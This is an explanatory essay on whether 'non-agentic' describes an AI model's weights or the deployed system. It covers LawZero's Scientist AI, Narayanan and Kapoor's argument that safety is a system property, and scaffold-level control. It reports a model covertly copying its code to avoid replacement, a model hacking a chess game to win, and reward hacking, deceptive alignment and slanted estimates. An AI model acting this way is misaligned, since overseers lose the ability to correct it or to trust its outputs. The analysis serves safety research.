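# Whether non-agency belongs to an AI model's weights or to the deployed system

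## Weights, scaffolds and two meanings of "non-agentic"

Non-agentic AI is a proposed kind of AI that would predict and explain very well but pursue no goals. Its advocates hope to get most of the scientific value of a highly capable AI without the danger of one that pursues goals nobody gave it. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. "Non-agentic" can describe either the trained model, which is a file of numbers, or the whole product that people build around it, and a statement that is true of the model may be false of the product.

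### From weights to a deployed system

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The network's weights are numbers used in those steps, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The trained network is a function from inputs to outputs. A language model, for instance, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The same text yields the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding differences, and the network does nothing between runs.

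Ordinary code has to supply the rest. Engineers call this code the model's scaffold or, in benchmark testing, its harness. It controls what goes into the model, what happens to the output and which tools that output can trigger. Even a plain chatbot needs a small scaffold to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again until the reply is complete. An agent needs only somewhat more. Suppose someone wants a train ticket for Friday. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of commands that the scaffold can carry out. The model outputs one of those commands, a search for Friday trains. The scaffold detects the command, runs the search on a real website, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The model then outputs a command to buy a seat on the 9.40, and the scaffold submits the order with a stored card number.

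At every step, the network turned text into text. The purchase happened because a programmer wrote code that converts certain strings into orders, and a user gave that code a payment card. Without the code, the same weights would still produce the purchase command, but it would have no effect. The weights still influence the outcome, since another model in the same scaffold might ask for confirmation first or pick the cheapest train. The disposition of a set of weights is what it tends to do across many prompts and scaffolds, and copying the weights file copies the disposition too. The deployed system is the combination of weights, scaffold, interface, permissions and operator in use. It includes the operator because a person can do the scaffold's job by hand, reading each answer, carrying it out and typing in what happened.

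*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that this procedure would work even on a model designed to have no goals. A user would ask the model how to achieve some end (the paper's example is a dangerous new weapon), then keep feeding in what they observe after each action. The paper classes this conversion as misuse and proposes technical guardrails, security and law to prevent it.

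### The Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). In *Introducing LawZero*, he said he was responding to experiments on existing models. One model, on learning that a new version was about to replace it, covertly embedded its code in the system where the new version would run. Another, facing defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win. Both models must have had a scaffold that gave them access to a computer, so the incidents involve a system as much as a set of weights. Bengio, however, attributes the behaviour to training. He argues that people write with purposes, so a network that learns to continue human text also learns to continue pursuing the goals in it, and that later training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio,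 Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the feared result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that the system's stated outputs may not reveal.

LawZero's alternative is built around a Predictor, written Q, which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. LawZero intends to train the Predictor by a method that never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor then rates each step, and averaging over several sketches can improve on its first estimate. The third component, the Scaffold, is the code that queries the Predictor and decides what the system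 outputs. It applies a Guardrail, a rule that withholds an output or blocks an action when the Predictor estimates too much added risk of harm. In one example, a user enters the statement that a certain procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the procedure will succeed and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

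### Where the three parts of agency lie

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's account of agency, which the Scientist AI is supposed to lack. It defines agency as the degree to which an actor "rationally" exerts control over the world, and breaks it into affordances (means of action), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. The paper argues that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. A brilliant and determined system with no means of action cannot affect anything, and a system with vast means but no preferences has no reason to use them one way rather than another. LawZero plans to pursue intelligence while keeping affordances and goal-directedness low.

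Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues start from a weighing scale, which can only show a number. A robot that plays chess can do a little more, and a language model connected to the internet can do far more, from sending emails to running code. Affordances belong almost wholly to the deployed system, since the same weights may or may not have internet access, depending on the surrounding code and permissions. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI confined to a sealed computer has some affordances, because its operators read what it writes. They also count the Predictor's lack of freedom over its output as a limit on affordances, since each query has only one correct probability. That limit would have to come from training, and so from the weights, and it holds only to the extent that training brings the Predictor close to the correct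 answers.

Intelligence, the ability to learn, remember and reason, is mostly in the weights. But the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the scaffold has to store any record of past queries. The scaffold also has to handle any search or database lookup that gives the Predictor new information.

Goal-directedness can come from a model's weights or from the system built around them. Fornasiere and colleagues define it as breaking a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one whose designer artificially counts one class double does. The researchers hold that a language model, as a predictor of human text, is not goal-directed, but that people can easily give it goals through scaffolding, instruction tuning (further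 training on examples of instructions properly followed) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Of these three methods, only scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged.

Some behaviour comes from both the weights and the deployed system. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that a text predictor often behaves like an agent when the surrounding text sets up a goal, because it imitates people and people are agents. In such cases the goal comes from the prompt and the tendency to stay in character from training.

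The three-part definition is also awkward to apply to weights alone, because a file on a disk has no affordances. If agency requires a high score on all three parts, every set of weights is non-agentic until somebody runs it, including one that would deceive its users at the first opportunity. A useful claim about weights has to concern goal-directedness specifically, and how the network would use its outputs when run.

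### The weights claim and the system claim

"Non-agentic" can describe either a model's weights or the deployed system. The *weights claim* is that the trained predictor does not itself choose its outputs to bring about outcomes. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as no preference among those consequences shapes the answers. The *system claim* is that the system in use does not pursue goals by acting on the world. It concerns the combined behavior of the weights, code, permissions and people, whatever the reason for that behavior.

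LawZero's technical work makes only the first of these claims. Bengio and colleagues define a system as a Scaffold plus the Predictor or Predictors it calls. They note that a Scaffold may also call an untrusted agentic model, so the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. They put any agency a task requires in explicit code that people can audit, rather than in learned weights. LawZero calls this explicit agency, as opposed to implicit agency. The press release for the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also says that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

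Less technical statements do not separate the two meanings. In *AI Scientists*, an earlier post on the same idea, Bengio proposed building only AIs that put forward theories but "do not act in the world and have no goals". Whether a model acts in the world depends on its deployment, and anyone can change that by connecting it to a tool. The model would still have no goals after that change if "no goals" means that it acquired none in training, since that is a property of the weights.

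The Guardrail shows how closely the two can be joined in one device. Designers first name a harmful event, H. For each answer the Scaffold obtains two estimates from the Predictor, the probability of H if the answer goes out and the probability of H if it does not, and compares them as log-odds:

added risk = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A negative difference counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. For the toxin query, the first probability was 0.30. LawZero gives no figure for the second, but if it were 0.01, a value invented here for illustration, the added risk in log-odds would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. People choose H and α and write them into the code, while the weights produce the two probabilities.

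By the symmetry test of Fornasiere and colleagues, this rule is goal-directed, since it favours futures without H over futures with it. Bengio and colleagues accept this and describe the guarded Predictor as intentionally sensitive to consequences. They see no conflict with their claim about Q because the rule belongs to the Scaffold. Their position is consistent, but it means that even a Scientist AI that only answers questions contains a preference about outcomes. Such a system would still have very little power to act on the world beyond keeping silent.

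### An invented example: three sales emails

The following example is made up and uses round numbers and a simpler rule than LawZero's. A company has three drafts of a sales email and a predictor that estimates, for each draft, the chance that sending it would lead to a sale and the chance that it would harm the recipient. A short program collects the estimates and sends one draft. The last column of the table is for a second predictor, identical to the first except for one number.

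| Draft | Chance of a sale | Chance of harm, first predictor | Chance of harm, second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The program originally sends the draft with the highest chance of a sale, which is draft 3 with the first predictor. A programmer then adds a line that rules out any draft whose chance of harm exceeds 0.05. This excludes draft 3, at 0.20, so the program sends draft 2. The weights are unchanged and the predictor returns the same six numbers as before, so the change in behavior comes entirely from the system. The system still pursues sales, but the rule limits how it can do so.

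Now the company installs the second predictor and leaves the code unchanged. This predictor returns a harm estimate of 0.02 for draft 3, which is below the 0.05 limit, so the program sends the draft again. This time only the weights have changed. An auditor who read the code would find the same sales goal and the same limit, and would not learn why the estimate fell.

The second predictor may have given a lower estimate because it had less data on complaints and made a mistake, or 0.02 may be the better estimate and the first predictor was wrong. The weights claim would be false only if the second predictor gave the low figure because a low figure gets the email sent. A single estimate isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument, although such a mistake can also get the email sent.

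Neither claim implies the other. If the first predictor only answers the program's queries, the weights claim is true of it, but the system claim is false of the program, which uses those answers to pursue sales. Now suppose the second predictor does skew its estimates to get emails sent, but the company disconnects it from the mail server and has it write its numbers to a file. The weights claim is then false, but the system claim is true as long as nobody opens the file.

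## The view that agency belongs to the deployed system

If the same weights can serve both a program that pursues sales and a program that only writes numbers to a file, it may seem pointless to ask whether the weights themselves are agentic. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a similar, well-known argument about safety. They reject an assumption they find throughout the field, that developers can make AI safe by working on the model alone. Part of their reasoning also applies to agency.

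### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and might mention an urgent deadline on the victim's project and ask them to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including for people who wanted help with marketing.

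The general argument is that whether an output does harm depends on what people do with it. The facts that decide this are often missing from the prompt, and an attacker can deliberately leave them out. The model then cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. More training or intelligence would not help, because the model would still give the same output probabilities to any two people who typed the same words. Suppose one in every thousand requests for an email about an urgent deadline comes from a phisher. A model that refuses them all turns away 999 honest users for each phisher, while a model that grants them all helps every phisher.

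LawZero's Guardrail has this limit too. For the deadline email, even a perfectly calibrated Predictor could only estimate the average risk across everyone who might send that request. The Scaffold would then release the email to both the phisher and the marketer, or withhold it from both.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never assist an attacker would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Their disinformation example is more relevant to a system that aims at honesty. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore ask a completely truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context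 afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Analysts who review an account after the fact also have more evidence than a model judging one request, since they can look at hundreds of queries together and sometimes at the attack itself. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it is convenient. If it were one, a company could establish once whether a model was fit for release, and courts would have a clear test of liability. A certificate that some weights were non-agentic would be convenient for the same reasons.

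*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the risks of giving a model more context. Access to users' personal information could help the model judge their intentions, but it would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. It would also create a new way for the data to leak.

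The 2024 essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, including mundane cases such as students using a model to do their homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to many other failures, including bias, accidents and reward hacking (scoring well on a training objective in a way its designers did not want), but "less strongly", and they do not analyse those fully. They also make exceptions within misuse. A model can refuse to produce sexual images of children without further context, because these are harmful however they are used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all intimate images,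 because that would inconvenience legitimate users much less than blocking all emails.

### From safety to agency

The 2024 essay does not address whether agency is a property of models, so the following example extends its argument. Suppose a journalist asks a model for the probability that copper will cost more next month. The model returns 0.6, and the journalist puts the number in an article. A trading firm sends the same question to a copy of the same weights. The firm's code repeats the question every hour, records the answers and buys copper whenever the probability exceeds 0.55. The firm's system has a goal, profit, which comes from the firm's instructions and its trading rule. The system persists because the code runs in a loop and stores what has happened, and it can affect the market because the firm gave it a brokerage account. The goal, the loop, the stored record and the account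 are all outside the weights. The model receives the same question both times, so it cannot change its answer depending on who is asking.

On this reasoning, whether the weights are agentic depends on the surrounding system, just as whether the deadline email is phishing depends on more than its text.

*AI as Normal Technology* comes close to the same conclusion. It breaks a phishing attack into tasks such as scanning social media profiles, choosing targets and writing messages, and notes that none is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and information about that combination exists "only in the attacker's orchestration code". This code is a scaffold, and the plan that directs the tasks to an end is an assigned goal.

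LawZero partly accepts this view. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that a text predictor "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding", so on LawZero's own account, one cannot tell from the weights alone whether the system around them has goals. This concession applies to ordinary language models, and the Predictor may imitate people less, leaving less of that imitation for a scaffold to exploit. Fornasiere and colleagues still expect that people could misuse the finished Scientist AI, and they call for restricted and regulated access. For a public version, they suggest two limits on the interface, which is part of the deployed system. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how agents behave, which would rule out asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

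The same paper seems to go further in a footnote, which states that the Scientist AI has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world and that a user has no way to instil one. This may be true of the weights, since asking questions does not alter them. But once a user runs the experiments that the answers suggest and reports the results, the system that includes the user does intervene in the world to resolve uncertainty.

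### Control outside the model

If agency depends on the deployed system, engineers can limit it there. *AI as Normal Technology* argues for doing so by distinguishing capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. The worry about loss of control is that AI systems will become more capable, gain power as a result, and then be impossible for people to restrain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing and want to stop it from turning into dangerous power. They contrast this with the approach of researchers who expect capable systems to gain power anyway and so try to align them with human interests. Power in this sense is close to what LawZero calls affordances, while alignment tries to change what a system is directed at.

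In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe many forms of control between leaving safety to the model and having a person approve every action. These include audits before deployment, monitoring during use, least privilege, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and designs that make actions reversible. They doubt that requiring approval for every action works in most settings, because the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business. An operator can apply all of these controls without changing the weights.

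Some of them come from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from the way components interact, so it can't be judged from one component alone. Whether a valve in a nuclear plant is safe, for example, depends on how the plant uses it. Accidents can happen even when every part works to specification. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the legs sent a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software, as its requirements allowed, accepted the signal and shut off the engines too early. Agency can emerge from components in a similar way. The copper model does not pursue profit and the trading code cannot forecast prices, but together they trade for profit.

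The properties of components are still meaningful under Leveson's argument. Engineers specify how much pressure a valve can withstand, and they need that number to analyse the plant. A finding that certain weights do not slant a model's answers toward some outcome could serve the same purpose in analysing an AI system.

Eric Drexler, who has long objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent, proposes controlling AI through the way its work is organised. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of a series of twenty-seven articles, describes intelligence as a resource that people can organise much as institutions organise skilled work. In what he calls an agency architecture, several models propose competing plans and criticise one another's, and people choose a plan with advice from AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed authority and resources,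 while others monitor the results. Human institutions already work like this, and have sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding or controlling the whole project. In a post on the same idea, which he calls the open agency model, Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so a very capable model can fill a narrow role.

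Drexler expects trustworthy results to come from this structure, which doesn't depend entirely on any one component. Rivals, critics and monitors with different training and limited channels of communication would find it hard to collude. LawZero's design also relies partly on structure. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the component that generates hypotheses to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them. Because the design then depends on the estimator, LawZero needs a claim about the Predictor's weights, whereas Drexler doesn't need one about any particular set of weights. Drexler's approach could still fail, because models trained on similar data may share the same faults, and a monitor with the same slant as a planner may not report that slant.

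### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability. To illustrate, they sketch how an agent would work at five levels of autonomy, using the same model that can operate a computer, the same tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

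At the lowest level of autonomy the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At the second level the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any time. At the third the user is a consultant, who can comment, request changes and pause the agent but may have no way to take control of it. At the fourth the user is an approver, and at the fifth only an observer. These levels are illustrated with sketches rather than experiments, but they make it plausible that a very capable model can be part of a system with little autonomy. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify how autonomously an agent behaves, and they define an agent as a compound software system containing one or more models.

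Other researchers have tried to rate autonomy directly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one rating for what it can technically do and another for how much autonomy its organisation allows. The capability rating limits how much autonomy the organisation can grant, but the organisation may grant less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports a pilot in which researchers rated agent applications by inspecting their code, which makes sense only if much of an agent's autonomy is in the scaffold. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, most evaluations still rely on capability benchmarks, and one influential scheme has autonomy rise as AI becomes more general. These positions are compatible if greater capability makes more autonomy possible and designers decide how much of it to use.

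However, evidence about autonomy does not settle the question of agency, because Feng and colleagues treat the two as distinct. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" can mean any impetus to act. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this sense depends partly on deployment, since tools belong to the system. But the definition does not specify whether the impetus to act comes from the user, the prompt or training, and the five-level illustration uses the same model and tools at every level.

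Some of the design also depends on the weights. Code can block a purchase until the user clicks a button. But at the lowest level of autonomy, the agent must also recognise when a choice depends on the user's preferences and stop there. Feng and colleagues list reliable recognition of such moments as an open question. A model that missed them, or had learned to continue anyway, would have more autonomy in practice than its designers intended.

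### Goals learned in training

The argument about safety extends to agency for affordances and for goals that somebody assigns. A model that outputs a command has no reliable information about whether code will run it, and a predictor that estimates a price has none about whose plan the estimate will serve. Goals acquired in training are different, because a model can be disposed to mislead without information about the user's purpose. If raters preferred reassuring answers during training, for example, a model might learn to understate the side effects of drugs, and it could do so to a patient, a doctor and a regulator alike. Unlike the phisher's hidden attachment, this slant is already in the weights, and every scaffold that uses the model's estimates of side effects inherits it unless something corrects it.

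Poor data could produce the same slant by mistake, as with the low harm estimate in the three-email example. The slant is implicit agency only if the model gives the low figure because low figures win approval.

Either way, the scaffold lacks the information. To find the slant, someone has to compare the model's answers with the facts or examine the network's internals. The scaffold can limit the damage, for example by checking each estimate against a second source, but it helps to know which answers need checking.

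In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of failure misalignment, meaning that an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user although no user means harm. They again place the main defence downstream, in measures such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection of critical infrastructure. They also argue that organisations try systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. In their example, if a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

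That argument works for failures that show up early but is weaker against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in tests and does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they regard it as an engineering problem for developers to address before and during deployment. They count the ability to examine a system's internals among defenders' advantages, and for a learned goal that means examining the model.

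Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some training designs make misalignment more likely, notably reinforcement learning that optimises a single objective over a long period. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, because its designers had rewarded points. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real settings, but they call research into less vulnerable designs important. LawZero's training method is an attempt at such a design.

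The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan coauthored a more recent paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. Such measurements could reveal that an agent often succeeds but behaves erratically. They would not be enough to detect a learned goal, since a model can slant its answers in the same direction every time.

Drexler also allows for learned goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he counts deceptive alignment and reward hacking among the real risks, though he sees them as problems of engineering and governance rather than inevitable results of capability. He writes that models learn goal-directed behaviour from their data and from reinforcement learning on tasks, and that context activates it. His article *The Resource Frame* describes goal-directedness in AI as "a range of learned patterns", whereas in living things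 it organises every capability. These learned patterns are in the weights, and Drexler denies only that they must form a lasting goal of the model's own.

### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts several points in the 2024 essay but rejects its general rule. He thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the context of use. In his view, finding the right level takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either do not help.

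The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not consider alignment or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) useless, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs. O'Keefe's conclusion is compatible with the phishing argument, since it can be worth training a model to refuse some requests even if the model cannot recognise others as harmful. His claim is about where to intervene, and it does not establish that a property such as non-agency can belong to weights. Changing the weights may be a useful way to improve a system even if the property belongs to the system.

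Applied to agency, O'Keefe's position implies that developers should limit tools and permissions in the scaffold and deal with learned goals in training. The view that agency belongs to the deployed system is right about the prompts, loops and permissions that a deployer adds. But these don't show whether the model slants its answers to bring about some outcome, which LawZero claims the Predictor does not do.

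## The view that weights can be non-agentic in themselves

LawZero claims that training can produce a Predictor with no learned goals, whatever people later build around it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) makes the formal case. The Predictor is trained to approximate a mathematical ideal that has no preferences about the future, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Real networks fall short of this ideal, so the paper also argues that training is very unlikely to produce a network whose errors combine into serious harm.

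### Separating facts from claims

LawZero plans to rewrite the training data before training the Predictor on it, in a step it calls contextualization. This step classifies direct measurements, the outputs of code that has run, and proven theorems as factual observations. It turns everything else into communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a web page states that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the page stated it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that even a false statement then contains something true, namely that the source made it.

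The Predictor still has to learn which claims are true. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Suppose a trade magazine reports that a new coating prevents rust. The Predictor's estimate before reading this is 0.2, and it expects the magazine to print such a report with probability 0.9 if the coating works and 0.3 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to

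(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

If the manufacturer paid for the article and would have done so either way, both probabilities are 0.9 and the estimate stays at 0.2. The seller's purpose helps explain the text, but the Predictor has no reason to adopt that purpose.

This is meant to block imitation, one of the two routes by which LawZero thinks networks acquire goals. The Predictor still keeps its knowledge of how people pursue goals, which it needs to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues argue that someone could recover an ordinary text generator from the Predictor by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the source was to write it. The same weights would then imitate agents on request but give honest estimates in response to questions in the factual wording.

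That depends on the factual wording keeping its ordinary meaning. Most directly observed facts in the data come from science and mathematics, so on other subjects the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "people would say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because that is more economical. A single fact about a chemical compound, for example, can explain measurements, papers and translations that would otherwise need separate explanations. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. When an audience member at a conference asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) named this one. He said he had arguments against such a drift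 in meaning but could not completely rule it out.

### An ideal with no preferences

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the whole dataset. It starts from a prior, P₀, which gives a probability to every causal account of the world that the system can express and favours accounts with short descriptions. Conditioning on the dataset, Dₙ, gives

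Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of statement y in context x. No computer could calculate this exactly. The training objective, J, measures how far the Predictor Q is from it, and reaches zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every query.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data completely determine each answer, so nothing can choose an answer for its effect. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way regardless of who is sleeping under it. The comparison assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or selected the data to steer people, and the 2026 paper does not analyse such attacks.

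A real Predictor only approximates the posterior, so the researchers want it at least to avoid confident predictions that the posterior doesn't support. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a failure is any query on which Q is above 0.95 but the posterior is below 0.90, or Q is below 0.05 but the posterior is above 0.10. The researchers assume that training converges on the posterior across the queries people actually ask, so that errors of any fixed size become rare. Every failure involves an error of more than 0.05, so they can prove that failures also become rare with enough training. The proof is short, but the assumption is harder to justify. Even if it holds, a few bad queries may remain, and an attacker could look for them.

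A network may also contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio does not claim to have solved it. In the worst case he expects, the system reports uncertainty about something it could have worked out, and a cautious operator can treat uncertainty about harm as a reason not to act. Future events are not yet true or false, so he would ask about their probability instead. Whether the posterior probability of an accident lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite answer, although it may be hard to compute. The operator can also allow for error in the estimate, Q. If Q is within 0.01 of the posterior and the limit on risk is 0.05, the operator should require Q to be below 0.04.

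This covers knowledge that the system withholds by reporting uncertainty. A network might instead represent internally that a procedure is dangerous and still give a confident, low estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal beliefs may not be expressed in words, so the Explainer's hypotheses would not reveal them. They reply that such a network would be departing from the posterior, and that it could cause serious harm only if these departures were many or very large. Their case therefore depends on how likely training is to produce departures that frequent or that large.

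### Training without rewards for consequences

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer forecasting the result of his own World Cup match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A Predictor's forecasts can also affect the outcome if people act on them, and training that scored it on what happened afterwards could teach it to make the world easier to predict.

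The 2026 paper therefore forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether people have observed those effects or only predict or want them. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval and choosing among saved versions of a network by measuring their errors after release. Developers may later add observed effects to a larger dataset for a new training run, as ordinary observations. The rule covers the objective, the updates and the choice of versions within a run. It does not clearly cover a company that redesigns each new Predictor according to how well the last one sold, which would be a slower way of selecting for consequences.

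The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the wider proposal, lists among its "philosophically difficult claims" the idea of an AI that cannot model itself but can still predict the world. A forecaster that ignored its own influence would indeed be less accurate whenever people acted on its forecasts. The 2026 design avoids this by treating each released answer as an intervention. The Scaffold can ask what the probability of y would be if the system were to answer q, and the released answer should agree with the reply:

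q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" means that something outside the model sets the answer, so the answer is not itself evidence about the past.

Sometimes more than one answer passes this test. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast that puts their bank's chance of failure below 0.2, and the bank then has a 0.05 chance of failing. If they see a higher forecast, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 0.90. Both 0.05 and 0.90 would be accurate forecasts, and the choice between them could decide whether the bank survives. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the weights supply the conditional forecasts, but the choice is left to the surrounding code, the Scaffold, which must follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Fornasiere and colleagues note that ensuring such conditional forecasts are accurate remains an open problem.

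### A symmetry for having no preference

Bengio and colleagues propose using a network's answers to define what it would mean for the network to have no preference among outcomes, which a rule about training code leaves undefined. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year. If a Predictor has no preference about the result, swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout a question should not change its answer.

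The general version considers every possible world, each with a complete past and future. A reshuffle, σ, matches each world with one that has the same past, in such a way that no event's prior probability changes. If σx and σy are the statements x and y after the reshuffle, Q is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every pair of queries that Q can receive.

The posterior has this property. The dataset belongs to the past, so a reshuffle leaves it alone, and therefore

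Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ) = P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

The middle step holds because reshuffles preserve prior probabilities.

A trained network will almost certainly not have this symmetry exactly, because some of its errors will be lopsided, and a useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything has it. The researchers therefore require training to be symmetric, rather than the finished network. The objective must give Q and its reshuffled version, σQ, the same score, J(Q) = J(σQ), and each training update must be as likely as the matching update between reshuffled versions. They argue that an objective rewarding a preferred outcome would fail this test, because swapping that outcome with an equally likely one would change which Predictor scored better. They admit that the requirement is strong and hard to check from a network's behaviour, and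 have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

Their main example is a number, z, that moves one step left or right at each tick. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's forecast of one, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range makes itself true, so a Predictor could steer z without ever being inaccurate. The example assumes that all possible sets of forecasts are equally likely beforehand, which allows a reshuffle that exchanges left and right. If b(z) is the forecast chance of a step to the right minus 1/2, the symmetry requires

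b(−z) = −b(z).

Any push to the left at 3 must come with an equal push to the right at −3, and there can be no push at zero.

A Predictor that steered z toward 5 would push right at both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule. But steering toward zero means pushing left at 3 and right at −3, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not rule out steering toward a target that it leaves fixed. Such steering can be strong. With the largest permitted push, z would spend about 93 percent of its time within two steps of zero, while an unsteered walk starting at zero would typically be around 100 steps away after 10,000 ticks. The symmetry would also allow a Predictor to push z away from zero on both sides.

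In realistic cases, the protection depends on which reshuffles exist. Two coin tosses are easy to exchange, but a power cut has no obvious counterpart. A reshuffle could exchange the futures with a power cut for others of equal total probability, but there might be no short statement that describes those other futures. The Predictor could then not be queried about them, and the symmetry would impose no constraint, because it applies only to queries the Predictor can receive. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

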